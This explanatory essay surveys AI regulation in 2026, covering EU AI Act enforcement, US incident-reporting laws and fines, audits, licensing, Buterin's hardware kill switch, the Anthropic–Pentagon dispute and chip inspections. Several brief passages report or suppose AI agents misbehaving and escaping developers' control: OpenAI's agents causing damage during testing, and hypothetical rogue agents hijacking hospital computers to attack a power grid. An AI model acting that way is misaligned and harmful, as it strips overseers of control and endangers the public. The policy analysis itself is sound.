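How many people a measure affects also matters. From 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without people's consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban is outright, but it leaves almost every developer free to carry on as before.

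### Punishing lies and carelessness

The Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive practices, such as a developer falsely advertising that independent experts have tested its model, so this needs no new law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Ferguson is also a vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

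This is the least dangerous kind of coercion, because officials only have to obtain the company's records and prove that it misled people. They don't have to decide in advance how to build a safe model. But a holdout can describe a dangerous system honestly, and a tort suit can't recover more than the developer owns.

### Making developers report what they know

People can't sue, boycott or criticise a developer over an incident they haven't heard about. OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving since May 2026, according to the United Nations panel, but the public didn't find out until July. That is a good reason for a law requiring developers to report serious incidents.

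California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. To enforce such laws, a state needs staff who can understand the reports and a way to learn about incidents that companies hide. SB 53 helps bring hidden incidents to light by protecting employees who speak up.

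The penalties vary widely, as the table shows for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. It includes the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the bill's terms.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | How long the developer takes to earn that much |
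|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | About 30 minutes |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $1 million per violation per day, so $90 million for one that lasts 90 days | About 16 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

In the first race example, only a fine above $2 billion made being careful the better choice whatever the other company did. Even the European maximum is lower than that. Fines up to that maximum may persuade a developer to file a report, but they are unlikely to make it give up a valuable lead.

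### Audits that a developer can't refuse

Developers can decline an audit under California's SB 813. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would make audits mandatory for companies that train frontier models. These companies would also have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report incidents, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The government would license the independent verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this system.

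The state therefore has to be good at judging auditors, even if it can't judge every model itself. The June draft would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already tests models with developers' consent. Auditors would have had full access to a company's records, staff and systems every six months.

That access could be misused. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would require audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. An honest auditor might find real bias, but a government that licenses the auditors could use such audits to punish a developer whose chatbot criticises it.

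Compulsory insurance would apply even to developers that would rather go uninsured. The state would have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. If the minimum were $10 billion and insurers charged 1% of it a year, each developer would pay $100 million annually. The largest developers could afford that but most start-ups couldn't, so the rule should apply only to models capable of causing damage on the scale of $10 billion.

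### Europe's powers in practice

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The power to restrict access matters more than the fines, because a developer can't keep selling a restricted model in Europe by paying a fine.

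The office began in late August by asking some developers about their security and their use of outside evaluators, and asking more than 30 companies to summarise their training data. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they'd had, how these affected Europe and what the companies had changed since.

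Checking the answers takes staff. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If six people needed two months to test a model, the whole unit could test 36 models a year, with nobody left to investigate incidents. An open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the most demanding duties still rely on developers' own reports. It asks the EU to verify developers' claims about test results and computing power, and to impose fines and remove models from the market if questioning developers doesn't work.

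Europe has also delayed its rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring and lending. They won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Protections for people whose loan applications are rejected by software will therefore take effect later than checks on frontier models.

### Spreading power and income

Antitrust law might stop a cautious, honest company from owning most of the world's AI chips, which disclosure and audits would not do. Officials would need to see the contracts and shareholdings that connect cloud companies to developers, and have the power to block a merger or order a supplier to serve its rivals. A refusal to rent computers to a competing developer would be a good reason to intervene, and a stronger one than a large market share alone. Breaking up a leading developer might spread power, but it would also add a competitor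 to the race, which made disaster more likely in some versions of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

Taxes and transfers deal with a different failure. If automation makes society richer but leaves a claims handler worse off, the government can tax the gains and pay her. To do this, it has to measure AI profits, stop companies from moving them abroad, and get money to the people who need it. A 50% tax on $1 trillion of annual AI profits would give each American only about $1,500 a year, so transfers can't replace wages until AI profits are far higher. By then, most people might depend on payments that a hostile government could threaten to cut. Giving people shares they own outright would reduce this danger.

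Slowing AI down wouldn't remove the need for transfers. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the accompanying scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### Permission before training

An audit before release comes too late if a model can do serious damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Licensing would let officials stop the work earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments might introduce licensing in steps. Companies would first notify the government of each large training run, then submit an assessment of its risks, and eventually wait for approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

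Officials would need to know about every training run that might be dangerous, so most proposals use a computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 used well over this amount, but Kimi K2.5, which matched it six months later, used only about a seventeenth of the threshold. A licensing office that relied on computing power alone could stop the first developer to build a dangerous model and miss the second. Belfield acknowledges that large efficiency gains would weaken his proposals. He explains that regulators use computing power anyway because they often learn what a model can do only after someone has trained it.

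Licensing would be justified if developers repeatedly lost control of models before release, or if tests showed that one more step could be irreversible. The events of 2026 come close to meeting the first condition. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act stop short of licensing, and Fathom complains that the government needs more ways to make developers fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

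### Buterin's two fallbacks

Vitalik Buterin wants technology to spread power, so he has more reason than most people to distrust a worldwide limit on computers. In *d/acc* (2025), he still explains how liability and a temporary limit could work if superintelligence arrived before the defensive technologies he favors.

Buterin would begin with liability for users, because they decide what an AI system does. A customer who might have to pay for an agent's mistakes will look for an agent that follows instructions, and developers will compete to sell one. Since some users are poor or anonymous, he would also accept making companies liable if they build AI or offer it as a service.

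He also suggests holding owners responsible when an AI takes over their equipment while causing a catastrophe. If rogue agents used a hospital's computers to attack a power grid, the hospital would owe damages. Every hospital would then have a strong reason to repair its software, but the rule could bankrupt a hospital that was itself a victim.

Buterin admits that liability can't reach armed forces. He thinks they are the likeliest source of a disaster involving superintelligence, and safety laws usually exempt them. His second fallback would cover them too. It is a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. One version would work like this:

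1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in new industrial AI hardware, but not in laptops or phones.
2. Every week, the hardware needs digital signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for all the hardware, so the three bodies can't keep one army's machines running while they stop everyone else's.
4. If one body withholds its signature, all the hardware stops.

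Buterin would build this switch early and use it only if signs of catastrophe appeared. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centres, Buterin replied that an emergency button would be better than slowing AI now (Basu, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*).

The switch would take time to become useful, because older chips wouldn't have it. Suppose the world's computing power triples every year and every new chip includes the switch. After one year, a third of all computing power would still come from old chips, and after two years a ninth. The three bodies could cut the total by 90% only after slightly more than two years.

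Each of the three bodies could also stop the machines by itself, either by mistake or to win a political concession. If each body accidentally failed to sign one week in 1,000, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be 14% a year. Requiring only two signatures would make accidents much rarer, but two bodies could then overrule a third that had noticed a real danger.

Buterin calls both fallbacks stopgaps. He thinks anything possible on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop about five years later. He therefore accepts force to gain time for defensive technology, provided it applies equally to everyone. This concedes much less than permanent licensing would, and it is hard to see what else could stop a determined holdout within weeks.

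### Congress and the states

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The Trump administration and its allies had spent much of the previous 18 months trying to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| When | Attempt | What happened |
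|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order that set up a task force to sue states and threatened their broadband funding | Colorado weakened its AI law after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled |
| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress hasn't passed one |
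| June 2026 | A three-year freeze on state rules about AI development, in the Great American AI Act | 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal to declare that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws | The commission asked for comments |
| July 2026 | Limits on new state duties for developers, in the FRONTIER Act | In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand |

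According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Her new version would make the federal law a minimum. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so regulation has better prospects from January. They hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of as many as 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

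The mildest measures are probably the easiest to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo told an industry conference in September that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Some lawmakers also want companies to maintain a way to shut their systems down, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence permanently is much further from passing, although 64% of Americans said in a September poll that AI was developing too fast.

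### How governments have already pressured AI companies

Opponents of regulation say that a state with more power over AI will abuse it, and they can point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) describes the dispute, which concerned the use of Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and possible surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic insisted on restrictions. Trump ordered federal agencies to sever ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk.

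In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the label. She found that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). But the Pentagon had also applied the label under a second law. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation while it considered the case, though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work.

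In her full ruling in August, Lin held that the designation was unlawful and pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A Pentagon official then said the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

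The government did all this without any law written for frontier AI, so leaving AI unregulated wouldn't have protected Anthropic. But a licensing law would have given officials more leverage. A developer that gets 2% of its revenue from the Pentagon can survive losing those contracts, while losing a licence could cost it the other 98% as well.

Governments can also do favours. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November during a national security scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors. Lobbying a board isn't coercion in itself, but the directors had an obvious reason to listen because Nvidia needs export licences from the same administration.

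### One project and many inspectors

Proposals to combine frontier developers under government raise a larger worry. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies fund a joint project with private companies, starting with a pilot and eventually absorbing the remaining projects. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the technology to large companies or a single country, and that access to chips would encourage companies to join.

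A single project would end the race among its members. It would also give its leaders exclusive access to the best AI, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Involving several governments would reduce this risk if each could inspect the models and refuse to go along with the others, but much less if the American president could overrule them. A merger is hard to undo, so it needs a stronger justification than licensing. A dangerous race that licensing had failed to stop might be one.

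A limit on computing power needs inspectors even if companies stay separate. Under one proposal Belfield discusses, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an unreported training run may not answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating. If a company is secretly using 1% of its chips, a random check of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

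Belfield expects only five to ten companies to be able to train the largest models, so auditors would have few places to check. But they can't check chips in a data centre they don't know about, and extending a computing limit to laptops would require the mass surveillance that Huemer considered. The law should therefore exempt consumer hardware from the limit, even though this means the limit will eventually stop working.

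### What could restrain the state

Courts are the most obvious protection. Anthropic's case shows that they can help but are slow, since five months passed between Lin's first order and her full ruling. A start-up might have run out of money by then. Colorado retreated before any court had ruled, which suggests that the threat of a federal lawsuit alone can sometimes change a policy. Courts would protect developers better if a licence stayed valid while its holder appealed, except when officials could show an immediate danger.

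Expiry dates help because governments rarely give up power voluntarily. The audit and disclosure duties in the Great American AI Act would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. The need for renewal would force supporters to show that the rules worked. But developers could lobby against renewal, and the rules could lapse just as models became more dangerous. An expiry date suits an emergency pause better than incident reporting, because a pause does more harm if it lasts too long.

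Dividing authority makes it harder for one official to punish a company. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies federalism and the separation of powers to AI, and proposes that people, companies and governments check one another as well as the AI systems. In practice, the agency that licenses models should be separate from the armed forces that buy them, and states should be able to keep their own laws.

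The federal government has tried to weaken this division. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican lawmaker's frontier safety bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). When the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). States can still resist, but they risk lawsuits and lost funding.

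Narrow triggers limit what officials can do. The Great American AI Act defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action without real human oversight. A president couldn't easily stretch that definition to cover a chatbot that mocked him. It also wouldn't cover an employer that replaced its accountants or a developer that became too powerful. Those harms should be addressed with taxes and antitrust law rather than a power to halt training.

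These protections work best together. An independent agency with a broad mandate can still do a lot of damage, and a narrow law is little use if the official who applies it can ignore the courts. If a government won't accept such limits, the case for giving it licensing powers is much weaker, but the case for incident reporting still holds, because published reports give officials much less leverage over a company than licensing does.

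### Developers in other countries

A country can usually enforce its laws only against companies that operate or sell there. The AI Act reaches American developers because they want European customers. A developer with no staff, property or sales in Europe can ignore a European fine, and anyone in Europe can download any open-weight model it releases. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) adds that companies may move to whichever country has the weakest rules.

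A developer's own government may also protect it. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the EU said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Europe could still fine an American holdout, but doing so might lead to a trade war.

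Governments could reach developers abroad by restricting chips, because so few companies make the best ones. Belfield proposes barring countries without a certified system of AI regulation from importing advanced chips. America's export controls show how much this depends on enforcement. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026. A government that wants to sell chips may also be reluctant to withhold them. By May, according to Lau and colleagues, the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped.

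The remaining option is an agreement between governments. The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) before its publication, relies on a deal in which America and China check that neither is letting AI rapidly improve itself. Such a deal would make the race between the two countries more like the repeated game between companies, where each side restrains itself as long as it can see the other doing so. Europe is seeking a wider pact, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

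Chesterman is doubtful that governments will act soon. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that 100 or more had joined none. He thinks major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. But if governments wait for an AI crisis to fit new chips with Buterin's switch, the earlier example suggests they will need another two years before they can cut computing power by 90%.
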